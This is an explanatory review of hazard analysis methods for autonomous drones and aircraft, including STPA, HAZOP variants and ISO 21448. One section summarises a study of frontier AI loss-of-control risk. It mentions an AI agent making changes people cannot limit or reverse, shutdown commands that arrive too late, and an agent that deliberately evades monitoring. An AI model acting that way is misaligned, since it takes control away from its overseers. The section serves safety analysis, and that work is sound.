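| Controller | Command | Condition it depends on | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | "Abort landing" | Whether the garden is clear | Video over the radio link |
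| Landing software | "Stop motors" | Whether the drone has landed | Three lasers and a motion sensor |
| Motor controllers | Current to each motor | Whether the propellers should turn, and how fast | Motor speed sensors |

Even this small diagram shows that the landing software can send "stop motors" but receives no feedback on whether the propellers have stopped. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw of this kind, in which a program proceeds as if its previous command had worked.

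Engineers can draw the diagram before they have chosen any hardware. In *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Urano (2016) applied a related MIT method to the FAA's plan for bringing unmanned aircraft into US airspace. He argued that fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA were no use at that stage because they need a defined system with defined components. An FHA can start just as early, so this is not an advantage over every conventional method.

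### Four ways for "stop motors" to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four possibilities: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or holds it for the wrong duration. The last applies only to commands that continue over time. Suppose the drone's motors stay off for as long as the software sends "stop motors". The table might then read:

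| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not send "stop motors" when the drone has landed and the customer is approaching | H2 |
| Given | The software sends "stop motors" while the drone is airborne | H1 |
| Given | The software sends "stop motors" when the drone is resting on a surface too steep to hold it without thrust | H3 |
| Too early | The software sends "stop motors" when only one leg has touched the ground | H3 |
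| Too late | The software sends "stop motors" several seconds after touchdown in a strong wind | H3 |
| Stopped too soon | The software stops sending "stop motors" while the customer is lifting the parcel | H2 |
| Held too long | The software is still sending "stop motors" as the drone begins its next climb | H1 |

Some of these rows resemble the HAZOP of the "on ground" message, since both methods prompt the analyst to consider omissions and bad timing. STPA also requires each row to name the controller, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential because "stop motors" is the right command after a normal landing. They must describe the drone's actual situation. "While the software wrongly registers a landing" explains why the command occurs, so it belongs in the next step.

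Leveson and Thomas do not allow an analyst to delete a row because a safeguard exists. The remote supervisor might notice the customer approaching and stop the propellers by radio, but the engineers still don't want the landing software to leave the propellers running. Leveson and Thomas also describe the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe. An analyst who considers all four types can still miss the third row if they never think of a steep lawn.

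### Tracing the command to a wrong belief

The most dangerous command in the table is "stop motors" while the drone is airborne. To explain why the controller might give it, the analyst can look for a failure of the computer, a bad rule in the program, an unsafe command from another controller, or a flaw in the process model, which is Leveson and Thomas's term for the controller's picture of the situation. They call the contents of this model beliefs, whether the controller is a person or a program. In the drone's software, the relevant belief is just a stored value, "flying" or "landed".

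There are several ways in which that value could be "landed" when the drone is ten metres up:

| Problem with the information | Example on the drone |
|---|---|
| It is wrong | Moisture makes two lasers report touchdown |
| It is correct, but the program misinterprets it | A strip of parcel wrapping hangs just below the lasers, and the program treats any object that close as ground |
| It arrives late or not at all | The motion sensor's report of a continuing descent arrives after the lasers' vote |
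| The design does not provide it | No sensor measures whether the legs are carrying any weight |

The handbook warns analysts not to stop at a list like this. An analyst who considers each cause in isolation is in effect doing an FMEA, and can miss how the causes combine. In a full scenario, the drone might pause at ten metres while the supervisor checks the garden. Because it is hovering, its motion sensor shows no descent, just as it would on the ground. A gust blows a loose strip of wrapping across all three lasers, which correctly measure an object five centimetres away. The vote succeeds, the stored value changes to "landed", and the software stops the motors.

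Reversing the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the software must not send "stop motors" while the drone is airborne. This doesn't help a programmer much, but the scenario leads to a more specific requirement. The software must not register a landing from distance alone and must also have evidence that the ground is supporting the drone. The engineers might add pressure switches to the legs, but would then have to repeat the analysis, because a jolt when the drone releases its parcel could trigger the switches, much as the unfolding legs triggered the sensors on the Mars lander.

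The analyst also has to consider what happens between the controller and the propellers. A correct "stop motors" command might never reach one motor controller, or a drop in voltage might stop the motors when the software has sent no command. STPA therefore covers ordinary part failures, but the analyst finds them by asking how control could be lost.

### Requirements for small drones

In *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations*, Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou (2017) applied STPA to a generic small drone with rotors, a handheld controller and a display. They began with three hazards and nine commands, such as "ascend", "turn" and "deactivate", and derived 20 unsafe control actions, 31 causal factors and 70 safety requirements. They divided responsibility for the requirements among the aviation authority, the manufacturer, the user and the drone's automation,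 partly because they thought existing rules put too much of the burden on the user.

They then compared the requirements with the manuals of 19 popular drone models from ten manufacturers. The best model met 78% of the requirements that involved the manufacturer and 79% of those that involved automation. The worst met 30% and 21%. More expensive drones tended to meet more requirements. For the automation requirements, the rank correlation between price and the share met was 0.82 with April 2016 prices and 0.59 with May 2017 prices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the drones came in the same order whether ranked by price or by share met.

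These percentages are based on what the manuals contain, without flight tests. They also weight every requirement equally, so a manual in the user's language counts as much as a safeguard against shutting down in flight. The scores are better evidence of large differences between manufacturers than of how safe any one model is.

One of the 20 unsafe control actions is the operator's "deactivate" command while the drone is airborne. The matching requirement is that the drone "shall not be deactivated when airborne", and the operator is responsible for meeting it, with support from the automation. This is workable if a person is watching the drone, but an autonomous drone first has to establish that it is airborne, the step the delivery drone got wrong. Plioutsias and colleagues gave only a few sample scenarios, although they call scenarios a critical element of the analysis. They also did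 not examine the links between the drone's hardware and software. Their list is a good starting point for a drone designer, who would still have to work out how each unsafe command could arise.

### Air taxis and the rules around them

The largest of these studies concerns air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, examined flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They assumed an aircraft with a pilot on board, four to six passenger seats and no autonomous flight. They analysed the organisations around the aircraft rather than its design. Their diagrams include the regulator, air traffic control, the operator and the landing sites, and cover five phases from regulatory preparation to landing.

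The team found 317 unsafe control actions, too many to trace in full, so they ranked them and kept the 110 with the highest priority. They identified 377 causal factors for these and derived 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 distinct high-priority ones. Aviation experts then compared those with existing regulations, policies and procedures and found 56 gaps, 27 of which also affect helicopters.

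In one example, air traffic controllers clear an air taxi to continue at a height or on a route that conflicts with another aircraft. Neither they nor the air taxi's crew know that the other aircraft has left its planned route. The diagram contained no feedback from which they could learn this, so the team proposed an automatic alert for aircraft that deviate from their expected position, height or speed. Other unsafe "commands" are administrative, such as when an overloaded regulator might reissue a landing site's licence without an adequate risk assessment. An FMEA of the aircraft would probably not include either case.

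The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published the findings as CAP 3141, *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*, which it describes as a "live" document for the industry to adapt as it matures. The gaps are the study's most useful result, because a regulator can act on them before the aircraft enter service. They do not include failures of onboard perception or planning, and the team left autonomous functions for future work.

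The ranking is less reliable. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ranking as a way to manage the method's large output, and *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) does the same for ranking the requirements. A command's priority depended on the severity of the possible loss, the controller's position in the diagram, and experts' scores for factors such as detectability and likelihood. According to Elizebeth and colleagues, experts gave considerably different scores to the same unsafe control action. The team used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to reduce the resulting uncertainty. The simulation can show how much the ranking changes when the scores vary, but not which expert was right. The other 207 unsafe control actions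 did not go through the scenario step.

### What flight testers gained and what it cost

McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, report on the method from the viewpoint of people about to fly an aircraft. They worked at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre with a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 that had six electric propellers. They analysed 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions.

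Much of the benefit came from arguments about how the aircraft worked. The team first thought a "Datalink Management Unit" was a controller, but the design engineers explained that it was only a network switch. In another discussion, every team member insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, although the documentation indicated that it did. The engineer who had programmed the controller then confirmed that the instruction was in the code but disabled. McCafferty and Bumgardner conclude that the shared understanding from these discussions helped the team find risks it might otherwise have missed.

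They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis took significantly longer than their usual review of test hazards. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failure modes. For example, they could not determine from the analysis whether the batteries were the right ones. It produced only the hazard "aircraft performance is limited", which led them to discuss battery capacity. This difficulty arose partly because they had left commands inside the aircraft out of the diagram, since the design was already fixed and engineers had previously analysed its component failures.

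Most of their remedies were procedures because they could no longer change much of the aircraft. For instance, to prevent a pilot from raising the flaps at too low a speed, they asked the pilot to check the speed on a second display and say each action aloud before taking it. A drone that flies itself can't follow a procedure like saying each action aloud, so its designers would have to address the same finding with software or sensors.

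A person flew the aircraft in all three studies. The studies are good evidence that STPA can organise the analysis of a complicated operation, but weaker evidence that it can find an autonomous system's mistakes.

### Dependence on the diagram

Analysts using STPA can examine only the commands and feedback they have drawn. McCafferty and Bumgardner redrew their diagram several times, alternating between too much detail and too little, and another team might have settled on a different version. But Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in the step on unsafe control actions, but in the scenario step will still consider what happens when that feedback is late or absent.

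This answer works for a mislabelled arrow but not for a missing one. The handbook also acknowledges that control diagrams don't usually show purely physical relationships, such as which parts sit close together. Three lasers in one wet housing would look the same on the diagram as three lasers in separate housings, so the drone's engineers would still need the zonal safety analysis that the FAA describes.

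Analysts also differ in which unsafe control actions they keep. McCafferty and Bumgardner removed one because it required wrong procedures, poor communication and an inattentive operator together. Leveson and Thomas would probably have kept it, since procedures and an alert operator are safeguards that can fail. Elizebeth and colleagues call subjectivity a significant limitation of STPA. They used a template of typical causes for human and machine controllers, which they say reduced the differences between analysts. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA finds more causes than the older methods, and other researchers have tested this claim by experiment.

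### Doing without probabilities

STPA produces no failure rates, which its supporters consider a strength. Plioutsias and colleagues argue that analysts can calculate an accident probability for a complex system only by leaving out causes that are not random or have no data. In *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, a thesis about an autonomous wingman for fighter pilots, Robertson (2019) adds that calculating how often a component fails is different from preventing a hazard. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that the lack of probabilities also helped in practice, because their team could not dismiss a mistake by saying that the operator would never make it and had to consider when the operator might.

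Leveson and Thomas also describe a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that estimated a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. One poor estimate doesn't show that engineers should stop making them. A team with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first, which is why the air-taxi researchers brought likelihood back into their ranking.

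Regulators don't put a probability on software errors either, only on random hardware failures, so the disagreement with them is narrower than it looks. STPA can reveal that a strip of wrapping could cause false readings in all three of the delivery drone's lasers, but determining whether the lasers' random failures stay below EASA's limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour requires a fault tree.

### A place beside the FHA

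European law allows manufacturers to use STPA. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, explains that only the EU's regulations and implementing rules are binding. EASA's certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance are non-binding, and SAE's recommended practices are a well-known way to satisfy them. An applicant who uses another method has to persuade EASA that it is as good.

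STPA alone would not be enough to make that whole case, because unsafe control actions have no severity class, and EASA's failure limits and software checks both depend on one. But STPA can supply requirements that an FHA lacks. For the delivery drone, the FHA could rate "motors stop in the air" as catastrophic, while STPA adds the rule that distance alone is not proof of a landing.

Stoll applied STPA to parts of an unmanned aircraft at the German Aerospace Center and proposed a way to include it in future versions of ARP4754A, SAE's guide to aircraft development. Elizebeth and colleagues cite a joint evaluation by experts from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and other organisations, which concluded that STPA can identify relevant interactions and scenarios that current practice cannot. The CAA has also used STPA to study hydrogen refuelling and fuel cells. But a favourable evaluation does not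 establish which parts of an FHA an applicant may replace with an STPA, or how many scenarios are enough.

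## Why the list stays open for autonomous systems, and how the methods are being adapted

Neither an FHA nor an STPA has a natural stopping point, because a team analysing the delivery drone could always imagine another gust, garden or pair of coinciding faults. An autonomous drone lacks an airliner's service history and has no pilot who might cope with an unlisted failure. It may also contain trained software, which the inventors of the older methods did not have in mind. Engineers have been adapting the methods to these difficulties one at a time.

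### Duties that used to belong to the pilot

If a storm builds over an airliner's route, the pilot has to notice it and fly around it. Failing to do so is a human error, which regulators try to prevent through training and licensing. On an autonomous drone, noticing and avoiding the storm is a function of the aircraft, so it needs a row in the FHA. Mbaye and colleagues describe this as a shift of operational safety into design. US rules treat an aircraft's design and operation separately, which suits autonomous aircraft less well because the safety of a learned component can depend on where and when the aircraft flies.

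The list of functions therefore becomes hard to finish. An analyst might add "detect worsening weather", "choose an emergency landing place" and "abandon the delivery if a child runs into the garden". Pilots do many such things without instructions, so no manual lists them all. Mbaye and colleagues also want designers to write requirements for resilience, the ability to carry on in adverse conditions. People in aviation have traditionally regarded resilience as a quality of pilots.

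The delivery drone's FHA already needed different severity ratings for different places, and the ratings also depend on the mission. A drone that monitors a wildfire one day and carries supplies the next has two sets of functions and needs two sets of ratings. With 12 functions, three ways for each to fail, six phases of flight, five kinds of place and four missions, an analyst would have 12 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 4,320 ratings to consider.

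NASA's proposed method, Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA), has three steps. Software first searches old accident and incident reports for failures that might also affect the new aircraft. Reports of pilot error are useful because the drone's software will do some of the pilot's work, such as judging a landing site. Engineers then describe the aircraft's functions, operators and surroundings in a formal modelling language, which makes the analysis easier to update when the design changes. Finally, they simulate single faults, combined faults and changes in the weather, and use the results to rate the severity of failures across many situations. Once the aircraft is flying, engineers use its records to update the model.

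Parts of this already exist. Researchers have used MIKA, a NASA text-mining tool, on NTSB reports and on the voluntary reports that aviation staff send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Others have built simulations that trace a fault through a system. The combination is only a proposal. The CFHA paper says that an earlier attempt by the same researchers to join the tools lacked the integration needed to carry new data through to the models. The paper has no worked example, so it offers no evidence that analysts using CFHA find hazards that an ordinary FHA would miss.

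Mbaye and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Voluntary reports are incomplete, text-mining software makes mistakes that an analyst has to filter out, and a simulation reflects its builder's assumptions. For example, a simulated garden contains a trampoline only if someone put one there. The researchers expect that a team may not find every hazard early in the design, so they want an FHA that engineers can rerun quickly.

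### Harm with nothing broken

Suppose the delivery drone's camera reliably detects objects at least a centimetre thick, but a customer's washing line is four millimetres thick. The drone descends into the line and its propellers tangle, even though the camera met its specification and the software did what its designers intended. HAZOP fits this case poorly because it assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out. A team might apply the guide word "no" to "detect obstacle" and still not think of washing lines.

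Carmakers had the same problem with driver-assistance systems, and the international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses it. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that come from a design's limits or from foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 calls a weakness such as the camera's limited resolution a functional insufficiency. The circumstance that exposes it, such as a thin line across the landing path, is called a triggering condition.

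Engineers can search for triggering conditions from either end. They can start with the known weaknesses of a sensor or algorithm and ask what would expose them, or start with the operating domain and ask which of its conditions could cause trouble. Mbaye and colleagues note that STPA is making its way into the standard as one method for this kind of analysis. The standard also divides scenarios into four groups, shown here for the delivery drone:

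| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The drone lands on an open lawn in daylight, as it did in tests | A washing line crosses the landing path, and engineers know that the camera misses it |
| **Unknown** | A garden contains a sundial, which the drone would avoid although nobody has tested it | The washing line belonged here until someone thought of it |

Engineers or operators can deal with a known unsafe scenario by redesigning the system or restricting its use. For instance, the engineers could fit a sensor that detects thin lines, or the operator could refuse deliveries to gardens with washing lines. To reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios, engineers have to find them through analysis, road or flight tests, and simulation. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to find every unsafe scenario.

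That argument is difficult because a team that has found fifty triggering conditions may have found nearly all of them or only a few. Statistical methods can estimate how many remain unknown, but only under certain assumptions. Under ISO 21448, test data should be a good approximation of the real world, but the standard gives little practical guidance on collecting it. It was also written for road vehicles, so a drone maker can use its method but would still have to persuade an aviation regulator that the results are sufficient.

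### Perception without a complete specification

A programmer can write down when the landing software should register a touchdown, but not everything that a lawn might look like in every season, from every height and in every light. Engineers instead train the software on labelled pictures, which partly take the place of a specification.

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what a camera might see. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. Most would look like random noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. Testers of ordinary software divide the inputs into classes and try one example of each, but to do this with images they would first need a mathematical definition of a class such as "all images that show a tree".

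HAZOP seems well suited to finding difficult scenes, but its standard guidewords came from chemical plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a study of an automated vehicle that shields motorway roadworks, found that HAZOP did not seem applicable to vehicles without changes because the standard has no guidewords for an automated vehicle's tasks. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) notes that no systematic way exists to adapt guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of those adapting them.

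Zendel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Technology, avoided the need for a full specification by treating vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, which sends data to an algorithm. A hazard is anything along this path that causes information to be lost. They divided the path into seven locations and described them with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. They added ten guidewords for space and time to HAZOP's seven basic ones. The first three columns below summarise entries from their list, and the last applies them to the delivery drone.

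| Location and parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Glare hides a white hose on a pale patio |
| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | Fresh snow gives the cameras nothing to measure height by |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The software confuses one paving slab with the next and misjudges its height |
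| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The software takes the garden reflected in a patio door for a real one |

Applying 17 guidewords to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and after a year's work the contributors had 947 entries. Six vision experts then checked which entries were relevant to stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They kept 289, rejected 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone.

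When the experts searched three popular sets of test images for these 289 hazards, they found 34, 57 and 76 of them, so even the best set covered only about a quarter. Many effects involving several light sources, the medium or the camera's sensor were missing from all three. A stereo algorithm could therefore score well on these sets without being tested on most of the conditions that the experts thought might make it fail.

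Zendel and colleagues also ran six algorithms on the images. In the areas experts had marked as hazardous, the share of wrong distance measurements was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave results close to those for the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas did not explain the difference. One of the three image sets gave erratic results, partly because less than half of its pixels had known true distances.

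This is good evidence that the checklist points to difficult scenes, but it can't show that the checklist is complete, because the experts marked only hazards already on it. The six algorithms were also conventional, and a trained network might fail on different scenes. Zendel and colleagues say that the list is not final. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports over 1,000 entries, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) reports 1,470. The totals may not count exactly the same things, but they are consistent with a growing list.

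*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* also suggests using human sight as a substitute for the missing specification. If a person can still recognise a tree in fog, the software should be able to as well. The researchers used 954 entries from the checklist to decide which changes to an image matter for safety, then illustrated the approach with eight of those changes. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* extends HAZOP to how the software is developed, including how engineers collect and process the training data. For the delivery drone, this might reveal that every picture of a lawn was taken in summer.

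### Controllers trained by trial and error

Engineers can train a drone's controller as well as its perception. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps in the future has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Safety enters the sum only through the rewards that the engineers choose. If they reward fast deliveries and penalise only collisions, the drone may learn to skim past hedges, which nobody asked it to do.

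STPA is hard to apply to a trained network because the network may turn sensor readings directly into movements, with no separate "avoid obstacle" command for an analyst to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such networks. Analysts still begin with losses and hazards, but they divide the mission into phases instead of diagramming the inside of the controller. For each phase, they identify how the network's behaviour could be unsafe, then look for causes by running simulations with added wind, sensor noise, delays or obstacles. They use the findings to limit where the drone may fly and to change its training, then repeat the analysis.

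They tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest, modelled on a small research quadcopter. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver its load within 0.5 metres of the target. They trained it for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results are for obstacle avoidance in different winds:

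| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees instead of one and no wind, the success rate fell to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too strong or too weak. They recorded these under STPA's fourth type of unsafe command, which normally concerns duration, so they had to interpret the categories somewhat loosely for a controller that issues no distinct commands. They could link failures to wind but had only a limited understanding of why the network responded as it did.

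In the easiest test, with still air and one tree, all 20 flights succeeded, yet the drone broke the 0.25-metre rule. The team had defined breaking this rule as a hazard, but an engineer who looked only at the success rate would have missed it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence is too weak to support this. A drone that failed in 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row, and the tested drone was already breaking its separation limit. At the other end of the table, the 18 m/s wind exceeds the drone's speed limit of 15 m/s, so some of the failures at that wind speed may have had little to do with what the drone had learned.

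The team responded by adding training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether either helped. They also acknowledged that their tests may miss rare cases and that real flights may reveal failures the simulator can't reproduce. RL-STPA is a workable way to look for weaknesses in a learned controller, but on this evidence it can't show that few remain.

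### Systems that change after approval

A drone maker might send its fleet a new image-recognition network that handles trampolines better but sometimes mistakes an algae-covered pond for grass. The parts list and control diagram are unchanged, but the old failure analysis no longer describes how the drones behave. Engineers have to repeat at least the steps that depended on the network.

Some systems also change themselves. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which adjusts it. They found that earlier hazard analyses mostly covered the managed part and assumed that the adjustments would go as planned. Their version of STPA puts both parts in the control diagram and sorts the adjustments into four types. The examples here are for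 the delivery drone:

| Type | What the system may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only settings that don't affect safety | How often it uploads photographs |
| I | Settings chosen from a list that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | Which of two approved cruising speeds it uses |
| II | Settings chosen from a list, each safe only in certain conditions | A faster descent when the wind is below 5 m/s |
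| III | Settings that nobody could list or show to be safe in advance | New motor control after damage to a propeller |

Each type raises different questions. For Type 0, an analyst should still ask whether the program that monitors photo uploads could take so much processor time that the flight software runs late. For Type II, the analyst asks whether an old wind reading might lead the drone to use its fast descent in a gale. A Type III drone has to assess each new setting during flight, so the analyst also asks what happens if it is slow to fall back on a safe one.

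Diemert and Weber applied the method to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, the underwater vehicle's sensor slows down, but the vehicle relies on a wrong model of how speed affects accuracy, so it chooses too high a speed and records bad measurements. The examples show that analysts can use the method, but Diemert and Weber did not compare it with ordinary STPA or check whether other analysts would get similar results.

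Engineers also have to keep the argument for safety up to date. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including one for systems that change over time. They ask engineers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be wrong. One example is that the analysis has left out certain hazards. Because this doubt about the list's completeness is written down, reviewers can examine it after each update.

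### Guidance on learned components in late 2026

Aviation's existing software standards call for engineers to trace requirements to lines of code. That doesn't work for a trained neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Standards bodies and regulators have been writing guidance for this case since at least 2019, when SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI.

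The committee's main document, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and the committee's slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The document missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would need beyond ED-324 is due in June 2027.

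In parallel, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, presenting them as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a general framework for aviation. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, but not yet to reinforcement learning or generative AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

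The delivery drone would probably belong to Level 3, EASA's category for advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest AI concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and opened it for comment for ten weeks. A concept paper is not binding. A company that wants to fly a drone with a learned controller therefore has drafts to work from, but the controller, the drone's most difficult component, falls outside the scope of EASA's first proposed rules.

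### A short list of hazards and a long list of causes

The published analyses suggest that the list of failure modes grows mostly because engineers keep discovering new causes of known hazards, and less because they discover new hazards.

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Causes or scenarios recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater (Diemert and Weber) | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Wireless sensor network (Diemert and Weber) | 2 | 29 | 33 |
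| Underwater vehicle (Diemert and Weber) | 3 | 45 | 60 |
| Small drone (Plioutsias and colleagues) | 3 | 20 | 31 |

The last column understates the number of causes because Diemert and Weber recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action. They did so because the possible scenarios are "combinatorially many". For example, if twenty circumstances can each be present or absent during a landing, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations, and each additional circumstance doubles the number. Most are harmless, but engineers can't find all the dangerous ones by checking each combination.

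The hazard column is short partly because analysts keep it short. Leveson and Thomas advise using no more than about ten hazards, although a hazard as broad as "the drone hurts someone" would cover everything and be useless for analysis. A short list is also likely because a drone has few ways to hurt people directly. It can hit them, cut them, burn them or drop something on them, and an analyst can check a list of hazards against these possibilities.

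The check is worth doing because none of the three hazards in the STPA of the delivery drone's landing covers a battery that catches fire beside the customer. Even with a corrected list, it would not always be clear which hazards belong on it, since a drone could also cause a crash by distracting a driver. A careful team could probably get close to a complete list of hazards for one aircraft and one mission, although a new mission might add to it.

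Causes can be put into a short list too, if the categories are broad enough. In STPA, for example, a controller's information can be wrong, misread, late or missing. But a category like "information is wrong" is too broad to be much use to a programmer. Engineers write requirements for specific causes, such as washing lines and loose wrapping, and the list of those is open.

This difference matters for design because some protections work whatever the cause. A propeller guard protects the customer whether a wet laser, a software error or a strip of wrapping kept the propellers turning. The guard can fail, but it is a simple mechanical part whose failure modes engineers know how to list. Not every hazard has such a remedy. A parachute could slow a drone that loses thrust at a hundred metres, but it might not open in time at ten metres.

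### Hazard analysis of frontier AI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried the same kind of analysis on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They studied the risk that an AI agent writing code inside the company that developed it might make changes that people could no longer limit, check, reverse or stop in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to a real company's systems, so they built a generic one from public documents.

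They set aside fault trees and FMEA as too focused on the failure of individual parts, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined processes with a clear intent. They also rejected probability estimates because there is no agreed way to break the problem into measurable steps and no record of catastrophic cases. They chose STPA and two related methods. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks an early description of a system for missing controllers and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause harm.

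The STPA produced six losses and eight hazards. One of the hazards is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities. An unsafe control action linked to this hazard is a shutdown command that reaches the agent after it has already done damage. The remote supervisor of a delivery drone can make the same mistake by sending "stop" too late. In both cases the command is correct but late, so the analyst has to look for delays in the feedback or the decision.

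Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues identified about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in companies' public descriptions of their safeguards. For example, the documents named someone with authority to widen an AI system's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. This gap may exist only in the documents, since a company could have such a person without saying so. Using FRAM, the team described how a new model could arrive while the monitoring was still adjusted to the old one, as with the drone fleet that receives a new network overnight.

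STPA and STECA were applied with their default procedures. FRAM had to be changed because it assumes that technology behaves more consistently than people do, which is a poor assumption for an AI agent. It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which is usually reasonable for a drone but fails to cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

The study shows that the methods can produce plausible scenarios for frontier AI, but not that those scenarios occur. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the scenarios by severity or likelihood because they lacked the data. They also used a language model to suggest scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. The short list of hazards is also probably less likely to be complete for frontier AI than for a drone, because a drone can injure people in only a few physical ways, while an agent that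 writes code can affect anything the code controls.

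## Experiments that compare hazard analysis methods and analysts

Nobody has a complete list of the delivery drone's possible failures, so researchers can't score an analysis against one. They can instead apply several methods to one system, or have several teams analyze it, and compare the results. Most of these comparisons concern other machines, from train doors to nuclear reactors. Many test the claim that engineers find more problems with STPA than with the older methods.

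### Twenty-one students and three methods

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared FTA, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart in autumn 2014. They recruited 21 students, 16 on master's courses and five near the end of a bachelor's degree, and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, or the equipment that warns airliner pilots of a possible collision. The pairings of method and system rotated between groups, so that no method was always used by a stronger group or on an easier system.

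Each group trained in a method for two hours and then had two hours to produce a shared list of software safety requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then calculated what share of all the requirements reported for a system came from each method. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and calculated the share of types that each method covered.

| Method | Share of requirements | Share of types | Average time |
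|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

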